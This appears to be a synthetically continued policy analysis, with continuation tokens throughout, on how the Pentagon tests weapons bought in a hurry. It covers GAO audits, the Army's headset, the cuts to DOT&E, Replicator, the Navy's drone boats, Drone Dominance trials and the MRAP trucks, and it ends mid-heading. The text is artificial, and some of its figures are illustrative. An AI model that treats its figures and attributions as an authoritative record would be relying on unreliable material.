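The Army made almost 10,000 headsets in the first two versions, 1.0 and 1.1. GAO reports that soldiers found them hard to wear and that an Army evaluation found they performed no better than existing equipment. The program cost an estimated $1.8 billion. GAO's cost data imply that about $1.3 billion of this went to the effort that produced these two versions. Task & Purpose, a military news site, put the cost of the unused headsets at more than $1 billion.

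The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that Army testers had surveyed soldiers in several operational tests and that the results had led to changes. GAO criticized those changes as inadequate. Version 1.2 still had the problems with weight and poor low-light performance that users had reported in earlier versions.

The Army failed in two separate ways with the headset. It produced more headsets even after testers found serious faults in version 1.0, and it produced version 1.1 without any operational test. More time for testing might have helped with version 1.1, but for version 1.0 the Army needed a rule that tied production to test results.

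Canceling the test of version 1.2 probably did less harm. That same month, the Army approved the transfer of the contract from Microsoft to Anduril, a defense technology company. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the Army no longer intends to test, produce or field any version. The Army told GAO that the successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, builds on what it learned and will be easier to upgrade.

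GAO blames the outcome on poor use of feedback and on production that went further than the evidence supported. It does not mention expiring funds or a deadline for the Army to sign. Its explanation also does not depend on a machine-learning model, so the headset is evidence about fast programs in general rather than AI specifically.

### Whether early testing saves time

GAO argues that early and repeated testing gets a usable system to troops sooner, though a program manager with a delivery date may see it as a delay. If testers find a fault only after the company has finished the design or started production, the repair takes longer and affects more parts. GAO also compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine" because tests often reveal that a program's schedule was unrealistic from the start.

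Repeated testing can also shorten the final trials. When engineers and operational testers share data, the operational testers may not have to repeat the engineers' work. Releasing findings sooner could also help. Air Force test officials told GAO that they had traditionally withheld findings until someone signed the final report, which left companies waiting to fix known faults.

Some simple arithmetic shows when the argument holds. Suppose an extra round of tests on the Army's drone prototypes takes one month. A fault in the model would take two months to fix at that stage and eight months once production has begun. Finding the fault early therefore saves six months. If p is the chance that the drone has such a fault and d is the chance that the early tests detect it, the extra round saves time on average when

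6 × p × d > 1.

Early testing saves time if the chance of a fault is above 17 percent when tests always find the fault, or above 33 percent when they find it half the time. The chance of a fault in a new AI model could easily exceed either threshold, while the chance in a small change to a familiar radio might not.

GAO's evidence for the four practices is less precise. It took them from companies such as the 14 it studied for a 2023 report, which it chose partly because they were innovative and financially successful. It did not compare these companies with less successful ones, some of which may also have tested early and often. A company can also choose to sell a simple first version, whereas the Army may need a drone that works in fog from the first day.

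The F-15EX fighter entered the middle tier with mature technologies and moved to full-rate production within five years. GAO contrasts it with slower programs that started with immature technologies. But the F-15EX updates an aircraft that the Air Force has flown for decades. A better test would compare how often the 18 programs with immature technologies and the other 22 delivered on time, after adjusting for how ambitious each program was.

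The department and the Navy objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to and clarified that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that programs discovered late. Both sides thus agree that testing itself is not the main reason weapons arrive late. The department also asked what the recommendations would cost and save, but GAO did not provide an estimate. Early testing plausibly saves time, especially for new technology, but nobody has measured how much.

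### Which pressures the auditors blame

GAO's most direct statement about spending pressure is in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The report describes a system that rewards officials for awarding large contracts early and for "obligating funds rapidly to ensure the budget is not 'lost' to another program". According to GAO, officials too often measure success by money spent rather than by what troops receive. GAO prepared the report for a House subcommittee in about two months, mostly from earlier audits, and made no new recommendations.

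This supports part of the worry about deadlines, but the pressure is somewhat different, because a program can lose money to another program within the department in any month, long before the money expires. GAO also traces the problem to budget plans that commit the department years ahead, before anyone knows whether a design will work.

The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to build six Constellation-class frigates before it had finished the basic and functional design, and in November 2025 it ended work on four of them. GAO presents this as a case of starting too fast and does not mention a year-end deadline.

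Across the four reports, GAO usually attributes weak testing to a slow, step-by-step process in which programs finalize their requirements early, involve testers late and learn about faults after committing most of the money, though individual cases suggest other pressures.

| Case | Pressure on the program | Effect on testing | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA's planning tool | Deadlines of an unspecified kind | No power to require tests after the award | Officials make it directly |
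| Maven | Wish for new capabilities quickly | No clear standard for judging the companies' work | Officials make it directly |
| Army air-defense launcher | Push to send it to South Korea | Plans for less realistic tests, later reversed | Possible, but GAO does not make it |
| Army hypersonic missile battery | Late budget | None reported | None |

The air-defense launcher fires at cruise missiles and drones. In April 2025, Army leaders moved it to a rapid fielding effort, partly to get it to American forces in South Korea sooner. GAO separately reports that a test official worried that changes to a planned assessment might make the test unrepresentative of real conditions. The official's objection led the program to restore the original test conditions by November. A fielding deadline may have prompted the changes, but the order of events is unclear.

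The hypersonic missile program faced both a late budget and a shortage of test time, but the late budget did not cause the shortage. A stopgap law delayed the order for the third battery's launchers by six months, and the program did not expect this to affect its fielding goal. Test time was a concern because the Navy, which develops the missile, had not finished its design, and the Army planned to field it before the Navy did.

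Staff losses are another possible cause. Of the 48 programs GAO assessed against good practice, 40 reported difficulties with their acquisition workforce. One had lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of those who left. Most of these losses happened in 2025, so many offices were already understaffed when the rush to commit the reconciliation funds began.

GAO's method makes it hard to separate these causes. Auditors who check programs against a list of good practices will tend to explain failures by the absence of those practices, whatever else went wrong. They also rely on officials, who may blame the process rather than their own decisions. The report on waste includes its cases because they failed, so it omits any program that rushed to obligate its money and still bought something that worked.

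To show that spending deadlines harm testing, GAO would need to compare similar programs that signed contracts under different amounts of time pressure. Its 1998 review of year-end spending focused on deadlines rather than testing, and the recent audits do the reverse. GAO could make a modest start with the 44 AI contracts and agreements it has already collected, sorting them by signing date and comparing their testing terms.

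## What the Pentagon's operational test office has found and what it can still check

GAO's audits mostly describe how programs planned their tests. DOT&E has better evidence about the results, because its staff review test plans, watch many tests and judge independently whether each system worked. But in May 2025 the department eliminated about three-quarters of the office's civilian positions, so DOT&E's later findings are harder to compare with its earlier ones.

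### Test results from fiscal 2025

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers October 2024 to September 2025. The office published 28 evaluations of individual systems in that period and judged the quality of the testing in 26. It found the testing adequate in 16 cases, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, close to its average for the previous nine years.

DOT&E also judges whether the systems themselves are effective, suitable and survivable. An effective system can carry out its missions. A suitable one is reliable, and its users can operate and maintain it. A survivable one can withstand attacks, including cyberattacks.

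| DOT&E's judgment | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) | 89 of 167 (53 percent) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23 percent) | 77 of 159 (48 percent) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50 percent) | 40 of 132 (30 percent) |

The 2025 groups are small enough that these changes could be due to chance. If the true share of effective systems had stayed at 53 percent, a group of 11 would contain four or fewer effective ones about a fifth of the time. If the other true shares had also stayed the same, the chance of a suitability result as low as the one in 2025 would be about 6 percent, and the chance of a survivability result as high would be about 12 percent. The mix of systems also changes from year to year. The drop in suitability is the hardest to dismiss, but one year of results cannot show that new weapons have become worse.

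In ten of the 28 evaluations, DOT&E could not judge at least one of these qualities because early tests had produced too little data. It also gave reasons for inadequate testing in general. Some services had fielded a system without operational testing or tested a version that differed from the one troops received. Other tests relied on poor simulations or on ranges that could not create realistic conditions.

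DOT&E did not list spending deadlines among the reasons. This doesn't rule them out, since a rushed contract with too few test units would probably appear in DOT&E's records only as insufficient data. The office reviews systems late in the acquisition process and has little reason to investigate how the contract came about.

DOT&E approved 87 test plans and 28 of the broader strategies that set out a program's whole course of testing. It rejected one plan and one strategy because the programs lacked the resources to check their simulations against reality. Many approvals were conditional, often because a plan included too few test events or left out arctic and tropical environments.

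### Independent testing of AI and uncrewed systems

DOT&E's summary statistics do not separate out AI-enabled systems, so the titles of its evaluations and the list of programs it oversees have to serve as a rough guide. None of the 28 evaluations has AI or autonomy in its title. Only one covers an uncrewed vehicle, the Navy's MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone. Other evaluations may involve machine-learning models, since the name of a radar or command system rarely describes its software.

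The September 2025 oversight list includes at least six upcoming uncrewed systems, among them the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an extra-large undersea vehicle and a small uncrewed boat. During the year, DOT&E also approved a test strategy for the Army's Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, a middle-tier prototype that is not on the September list under its own name.

Much of the office's work on AI concerned how to test it. In March 2025, DOT&E sent Congress a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. The office's threat data unit studied 38 electronic warfare projects that use AI and produced 19 reports on topics such as test methods and performance measures. Another DOT&E program tried out procedures for headquarters staff who use large language models to summarize documents. The aim was to make sure that saving time did not reduce accuracy.

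DOT&E also lists uncrewed systems among the areas where the department's test facilities fall short. Ranges need safe areas where several vehicles can operate together, enough radio spectrum, and instruments to record what happens. The Navy will need realistic stand-ins for swarms of enemy drones and boats before it can test lasers meant to defend ships. These gaps would slow testing no matter how well a program's contract was written.

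### Middle-tier programs

Eight entries on the oversight list, including the XM30 combat vehicle and the augmented-reality headset, are labeled as rapid prototyping or rapid fielding, the two forms of the middle tier. GAO's count was higher. It found that DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

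The other 95 or so programs still have to test, but the service that wants the system plans the test and judges the result without DOT&E's review. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow a set of programs, told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO's review does not identify a program that chose the middle tier for this reason.

DOT&E puts a program on its list if it costs enough to count as major, attracts strong interest from Congress or the department, or provides a critical combat capability. A cheap drone with a new AI model would probably fall below the cost threshold, so someone would have to decide that it was important enough to list. The law that created the office does not mention middle-tier programs, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should. The department, by contrast, promised in its November 2025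 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* to remove "bureaucracy and reporting burden" from the middle tier.

### Systems in use before the results

Seven of the 28 evaluations were early fielding reports, which DOT&E writes when a service puts a system into use before operational testing is complete. They cover the Triton, the Army's new rifle and machine gun, software for air operations centers, and upgrades to fighter jets and warships. One is on the Next Generation Jammer, a pod that Navy aircraft carry to disrupt enemy radar. DOT&E published that report in November 2024 and its full evaluation in July 2025.

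The gap was longer for the billing software in the military's electronic health records. The department began installing the software in September 2022, and testers examined it in fiscal 2023. DOT&E's report came out in February 2025, when every major military hospital and clinic was using the software. DOT&E found that the software could not handle billing from start to finish and that staff had received too little training. By then, the program office had dealt with several of the problems.

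Billing errors are much less dangerous than a drone that mistakes tractors for tanks, but the report came at least 16 months after the test. A developer who updates an AI model every month would have replaced it many times by then, so a report that late would describe a model nobody uses anymore.

In another case, DOT&E ended its oversight before testing was complete. The office had overseen a portable chemical detector since 2018. After an operational test in August 2024, the manufacturer changed the software to improve detection and reduce false alarms, and added a part to prevent overheating. DOT&E removed the detector from its oversight list in July 2025, saying that development had stabilized. The program had not finished testing the changes and planned to decide on full production in March 2026. It had arranged a further trial of the changes with soldiers, but DOT&E would no longer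 check the results.

These histories are evidence about pressure to field systems early and, in the detector's case, about how DOT&E used its staff. None of them involves a known deadline for obligating money.

### The May 2025 order

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to stop any work that the law did not require. He cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and gave it seven days to end its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In the memo, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly.

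Published accounts differ on the size of the cut, mainly because they count different things. The figure of 126 refers to authorized civilian positions, 106 of which were filled. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reports 94 people (82 civilians and 12 military personnel). Some civilians may have left between the two counts. The new structure had 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The office therefore lost about half of its people but 76 percent of its authorized civilian positions.

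GAO also published civilian positions by unit, but those listed for May 2025 add up to only 89. The list may leave out a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the department closed.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
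| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026, the office had regained 15 positions, mostly in space and cyber. Land warfare had regained one of the 15 positions it had lost. DOT&E issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, and a stopgap budget law paused layoffs across the government in November.

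The loss of contractors also disrupted the work. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, manages the department's raw test data. After work on the institute's contract stopped, DOT&E's staff could not use the data properly for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified programs. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know well, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare.

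These accounts come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and they may well have seen the changes in the worst light. But DOT&E's annual report documents at least one test that its staff could not observe "due to staffing shortages", an August 2025 cybersecurity assessment of the department's cloud-based office software. DOT&E planned to read the testers' report instead.

An office that the department chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI was also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

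### Why the oversight list became shorter

DOT&E oversaw between 237 and 266 programs each year from fiscal 2021 to 2024. The number then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year. The *Fact Sheet* from the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports a fall from 251 to 152. The two sets of figures are probably compatible, because POGO counted only programs whose operational testing DOT&E oversees, while the official total also includes programs listed for live-fire testing alone.

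The new Army rifle moved from one category to the other. DOT&E published an early fielding report on the rifle in June 2025 and later stopped overseeing its operational testing, but the rifle was still on the September list.

Not all 92 removals resulted from the layoffs. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, some had been merged with others and the department had canceled others. In other cases, DOT&E decided that oversight was unnecessary. GAO did not publish the number in each group. Those numbers matter because dropping a canceled program does no harm, but a decision that oversight is unnecessary may depend on how many people are available to provide it.

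The timing is somewhat suspicious. DOT&E cut the operational testing list on the day of the Senate confirmation hearing for Amy Henninger, the nominee for director. At the hearing, she declined to commit to honoring congressional requests to oversee particular programs. She had not yet taken office, so the decision to cut the list was not hers.

Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff had more to do. DOT&E had about two programs for each authorized civilian position before the cuts and nearly four in early 2026. The ratio is a rough measure, because some of the positions are administrative and a submarine takes more work than a radio, but it supports what the action officers told GAO.

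### Duplication, delay and independence

The best argument for a smaller office is that the services' own test agencies already plan and run the operational tests. DOT&E reviews their plans and writes a separate evaluation, and in fiscal 2025 it approved nearly every plan it received. An official who wants to field a drone quickly could reasonably ask what the extra review adds. The report on the billing software also suggests that DOT&E's findings can arrive too late to be much use.

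Delay can also lead to deaths. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said the department intended to take more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in combat. On this view, troops are often safer with an imperfect weapon now than with a proven one in three years. DOT&E has accepted part of this argument. Carroll Quade, who was running the office when it published the annual report, supported the secretary's plans for faster buying. In the report, DOT&E calls for testers to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests.

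Critics reply that the services' testers work for the organizations that want the weapons. Congress created DOT&E after the M16 rifle failed in Vietnam and an Army air-defense gun did badly in tests. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* presents the same history as a warning.

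Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". A former Trump administration official doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law requires. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross quoted this remark in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also asked whether the department had considered that the services were reducing their own test capacity. If they are, the argument that DOT&E duplicates the services' work is weaker, because the services' testers may be short of staff too.

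The high approval rate is also weaker evidence against DOT&E's reviews than it seems. Program offices know that DOT&E will read their plans, so they have a reason to fix obvious gaps before submitting them. Many of the approvals also came with conditions. It is unknown how much the plans improved or how much time the reviews took. The department has not published the internal review behind the order. GAO's earlier audit of test policy offers little support for the idea that testing is the main cause of late weapons.

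Some critics suspect another motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the decision was at least partly a response to DOT&E's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense system. Nobody has confirmed this, and Golden Dome was still on the oversight list four months after the order.

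The savings are small compared with the cost of a failed program. The Army spent $1.8 billion on its augmented-reality headset, which equals six years of savings at $300 million a year. But DOT&E had its full staff while the Army was producing the headsets. Independent testers can document a fault and warn Congress, but the officials in charge of the program still have to act.

Duplication is a better argument for trimming DOT&E's work on familiar systems than for cutting its work on AI. The services have decades of experience testing trucks and missiles. For AI-enabled systems, the methods are new, experts are scarce, and a second team is more likely to find something the first missed.

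### A missing report and a closed archive

In the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law, Congress directed DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected its testing work. The report was due in early April, but DOT&E had not submitted it by May. In June, GAO wrote that DOT&E was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. On August 12, Warren and Norcross were still asking for that analysis.

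Congress had also passed a defense policy law requiring the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. Warren and Norcross argue that the department is not meeting this requirement. Without the workforce analysis, it is hard to say how much money would be enough.

Outsiders then lost easy access to DOT&E's findings. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website, according to POGO. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says that Henninger, by then the director, ordered the removal. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to read the reports. An official said the office restricted access because foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

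That concern is plausible. A model that reads 25 unclassified reports could connect a radar's old reliability problem with a ship's current software, even though each report may reveal little on its own. But the reports had been public for years, so anyone could have copied them. POGO found that the files were still on the department's website on August 17 for anyone who knew the addresses, and it has posted its own copies.

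POGO also argues that the removal breaks the law. One statute requires DOT&E to produce an unclassified version of its annual report that needs no special protection. Another requires the department to post reports to Congress on a public website. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to explain the decision by August 26.

### Fewer faults or fewer looks

Suppose DOT&E's next annual report describes far fewer serious faults. The weapons may have improved, or the office may have examined fewer of them less closely. In a simple model, the number of faults that DOT&E reports is

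reported faults = N × f × d,

where N is the number of programs it oversees, f is the average number of serious faults in each, and d is the share of those faults that its staff find. The values of f and d below are invented, but the program totals are real.

| Situation | Programs (N) | Faults per program (f) | Share found (d) | Reported faults | Faults missed on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
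| Before the cuts | 265 | 1 | 60 percent | 159 | 106 |
| Weapons improve | 173 | 0.5 | 60 percent | 52 | 35 |
| Staff find less | 173 | 1 | 30 percent | 52 | 121 |

The annual report would show 52 faults in both of the later cases, but troops would receive systems with 35 undiscovered faults in one case and 121 in the other. Neither figure includes faults in the 92 programs that left the list.

The share of systems that pass is a better measure than the number of faults, which falls automatically when DOT&E covers fewer programs. But the share can still mislead, because it will fall if DOT&E drops mostly mature programs and rise if overworked staff miss problems.

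The fiscal 2025 results provide little evidence about the smaller office, because most of the work came before the cuts. DOT&E issued 23 of its 28 evaluations from October through May, five in June and July, and none in August or September. It also issued none of its 15 other reports that year in those last two months. This gap is consistent with a sudden loss of staff, though late summer may also be quiet in normal years.

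GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls." As Military Times points out, GAO did not confirm any case in which a faulty system reached troops because DOT&E had missed the problem. Such a case would be hard to find so soon, because an undocumented fault has no test report and may become apparent only when the system fails in use.

Fiscal 2026 is the first full year under the smaller office, so that year's annual report will be more informative, if the public can read it. Records from military units would help even more, because they do not depend on how many people DOT&E employs. If DOT&E reported fewer faults while units reported more breakdowns, false alarms and accidents with newly fielded systems, the office would probably be missing problems. If units also reported fewer problems, it would be more likely that the weapons had improved.

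This comparison is still years away for the drones and uncrewed boats that the department ordered in the rush of September 2026. Even if their contracts are sound, DOT&E will need people with the time and expertise to examine the results.

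## Autonomous systems bought against a fielding deadline

Most small drones cost too little to reach DOT&E's oversight list automatically, so outsiders learn about their testing mainly from program offices and reporters. The best public records concern Replicator, the Navy's uncrewed boats and the Drone Dominance Program. Senior officials wanted all of these systems in troops' hands quickly, so the cases are mostly evidence about fielding deadlines. Only Drone Dominance also had a spending deadline close to a test.

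### Replicator's promise of thousands by August 2025

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. She promised that within 18 to 24 months the military would field several thousand autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in battle, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. The program had about $1 billion for aerial and maritime drones and the software to control them, according to The Independent.

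Two years is too short to design a new weapon, so officials looked for systems that companies were already making or finishing. The services and regional commands nominated candidates, and a group of senior officials chose among them. The first choice they made public, in May 2024, was the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone that Ukraine had already used in combat. Combat in Ukraine is a demanding test in some ways, but a war in the Pacific would involve longer distances and a different enemy. The department classified some of its other choices and released very few test results.

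*The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) was already questioning the program's future by January 2025. By the August deadline, the department had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that some had proved unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to build in the planned numbers.

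Replicator missed its deadline, so the deadline evidently did not push officials to field thousands of systems regardless of their condition. It is much harder to tell whether testing delayed the program, because slow manufacturing would also have delayed it.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator's work on attack drones and boats. Replicator's second phase, on defending bases against small drones, became Domestic Shield, which Joint Interagency Task Force 401 lists among its own projects in *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* (2026). According to MeriTalk, Hegseth gave the task force an initial 36 months and put it in charge of counter-drone research and testing. It can also approve up to $50 million for each initiative, so the same organization pays for the equipment and oversees much of the testing.

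### The Navy's uncrewed boats

In July 2025, the Navy held a test off California to demonstrate the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its side, jumped over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters reported the collision in August, based on videos it obtained and interviews with a dozen people familiar with the program. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, an accident involving another BlackSea boat threw the captain of a support boat into the water.

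TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) reports that communication failures and human error also contributed to the accidents. Both accidents happened during tests, which are meant to find such faults. After the second, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris, a defense contractor, according to StratNews Global's version of the Reuters report.

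By then the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. The Navy was therefore buying in quantity while tests were still finding basic faults. A software fault is easier to repair across a fleet than a weak hull because the company can send the same update to every boat, but testers then have to check how the update works with the software on other companies' boats.

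A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry". Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute think tank, said the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not do. Both treat early failures as normal, which is reasonable if the Navy buys a few boats at a time until the failures stop.

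Replicator's deadline was weeks away when the boats collided, but any connection between the two is a guess. In 2026 the Navy still planned to buy more small boats with reconciliation funds. In June 2026, Defense One reported that a Navy drone boat had rescued a helicopter crew downed at sea, apparently the first such rescue. One success doesn't show how reliable the boats are, but it is evidence from real use, which is rare for these programs.

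### Trials before orders

The Drone Dominance Program buys one-way attack drones, which fly into a target and explode. In July 2025, Hegseth ordered the services to put small drones into wide use by the end of 2026 (Defense Daily, *Hegseth Directs Widespread Use Of Expendable Drones By End Of 2026*). The program has $1.1 billion for four rounds of trials, each followed by orders. In Senate testimony, two of its leaders said the goal is to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028 and credited reconciliation money with helping the department move faster (West and Metz, 2026, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*).

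The first trial took place at Fort Benning, Georgia. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* and Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describe a fairly easy test. The second trial was harder, and S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official request to companies, sets out the plan for it.

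| | First trial, February–March 2026 | Second trial, August–September 2026, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | Department invites 25 companies | Qualifying event, then a paid order for 120 drones from each entrant |
| Pilots | Troops with two hours of training | Troops with about three days of training |
| Targets | Stationary, up to 10 km away | Stationary and moving, up to 20 km away |
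| Jamming | None at long range | Part of the scenarios |
| Live warheads | Optional, unranked, flown by company pilots | Part of the trial |
| Planned orders | 30,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |

The department planned to order the first 30,000 drones within days of the trial's end, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Eleven companies won orders. Officials cautioned that the ranking showed only how the invited companies did on those missions and was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry" (DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026)). Troops' opinions counted toward the score, so a powerful drone that was hard to fly could rank below a simpler one.

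The results of the second trial looked much better. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that all 11 long-range designs flew 15 km, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first trial had reached 10 km. If the 24 percent refers to designs, with one from each of the 25 companies, only six reached 10 km. At least five of the 11 winners would then have received orders for drones that had not flown that far. The department may have valued those drones for their work in towns, but the example shows that a place among the winners can be weak evidence of a particular ability.

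Part of the improvement came from the rules. A long-range drone had to fly 10 km at the qualifying event to stay in the competition, so the weakest designs had already left. This still counts in favor of testing, because the qualifying event removed those designs before the department placed its large orders.

### What the second trial could establish

Troops flew 1,858 sorties with 23 designs from 19 companies, or about 81 per design. By the formula for test size, 81 flights without a failure would show at least 96 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. If a quarter of those flights took place under jamming, 20 flights without a failure would show only that reliability under jamming was at least 86 percent. The department has not published hit rates, and it warned companies in the request that it would not share its scoring calculations. Reaching 15 km is easier than finding and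 hitting a moving vehicle at that distance.

Hurried contracts often leave testers with too few systems to test. The 120-drone order gave them plenty, including 20 with night vision. It also required each company to prove that it could build the drones on time. A company that delivered late was dropped from the competition and was not paid for the order.

The trial was less suited to finding faults in machine-learning models. The Department of War describes the drones it plans to buy as AI-enabled, but the request listed automatic target recognition and continued flight after losing the radio link as features of interest rather than requirements. Drones that depend on a skilled pilot compete for the same points as drones that use a model to lock on to a target. If a model mistook tractors for tanks, the error would show up in the score only if there were tractors on the range. Testers also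 could not count on getting live video and flight data from every company, because the request listed these as a preference.

One trial in Colorado in late summer also cannot show how a model performs in snow. The request called for drones that work in all weather and at night, but the department cannot test them in every kind of weather in a few weeks.

Safety approval is another possible gap. Before the trial, every live warhead needed either approval from the military's joint weapon safety review or a waiver. The number of companies that received waivers is not public. A waiver for a small, well-understood charge might be harmless, but the wording would also allow waivers for less familiar ones.

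### Deliveries and the September orders

The first orders ran late even though the trial had been quick. Companies were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By August 25, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the program's public tracker, and only three of the 11 companies had finished (Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The tracker's total of 22,320 is also well below the 30,000 officials said they had ordered. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from suppliers that American law allows.

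None of the drones from three companies, including the top-ranked Skycutter, had passed inspection yet. Roblin suggests that inspectors may have found problems with components or that the paperwork was slow. If inspectors did find problems, the department was still checking drones after a trial and an order, when it could easily have accepted them without further checks.

The second round of orders gives companies a stronger reason to hurry. A company that takes more than five months loses 20 percent of its payment, so a $4,500 long-range drone brings in $3,600. After eight months, the government may cancel the rest of the order. The penalty could tempt a company to ship drones it has barely checked, which makes the government's inspection more important.

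The trial also had to end in time for officials to sign the order before a spending deadline. In June 2026 the department said it would order the next 60,000 drones in September, and it announced the winners in the middle of that month. At the request's fixed prices, those drones and the minimum number of munitions would cost about $357 million. If reconciliation money paid for all of it, waiting past October 1 would have cost the program up to $30 million.

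No published account suggests that officials shortened the trial because of the spending deadline. The April request had already scheduled the trial for late August, which left time to test the system and place the order before the deadline. A program that knows its spending deadline months ahead can schedule a serious trial before it. But if the trial had revealed a fault that took six weeks to fix, officials would have had to choose between fixing it before ordering and keeping the money.

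### The mine-resistant vehicles of 2007 and 2008

The best-known fast military purchase of recent decades was of mine-resistant trucks for the war in Iraq. Bombs buried in roads were killing troops in Humvees, whose flat undersides took the full force of a blast. Mine-resistant trucks have a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast to the sides, a design southern African armies had used since the 1970s. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the trucks the department's top purchasing priority in May 2007. By mid-2009, the department had ordered about 16,000, and Congress had provided more than $22 billion.

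The Marine Corps, which managed the program, signed contracts with nine companies in January 2007 and ordered a few vehicles from each for testing. Testers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland drove them over rough ground and set off explosives under them. The program took a risk by placing some large orders before the tests were complete. It canceled an order for 100 vehicles from Oshkosh Truck after that design did poorly.

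GAO told Congress in October 2009 that the approach had succeeded. It credited the program's use of proven technology, its short list of requirements, competition among several companies and the government's decision to do the final fitting-out itself.

Troops still found faults once they began using the vehicles. The vehicles were tall and heavy, and many rolled over on weak roads or at the edges of canals. They were also too big for much of Afghanistan, so the department bought a lighter version in 2009. Their value for money is disputed. Gates credited them with saving thousands of lives, but the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in *The MRAP Boondoggle* (2012) that they saved few more lives than much cheaper armored vehicles would have.

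Speed did less harm here partly because a blast test on one truck is good evidence about other trucks with the same hull, while test results for a drone's vision model may not hold after the next update or in a different season. The Humvee was also an easy standard to beat, since any sound V-shaped hull was likely to protect troops better from a buried bomb. An AI-enabled drone has to be better than whatever a unit already uses to find targets, and new kinds of mistakes can cancel out the gain.

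Marines in Iraq had asked for these vehicles in February 2005, almost two years before the contracts. That delay supports the case for moving fast, but it happened because officials had not acted on the request, not because of testing.

### The unmanned systems portfolio office

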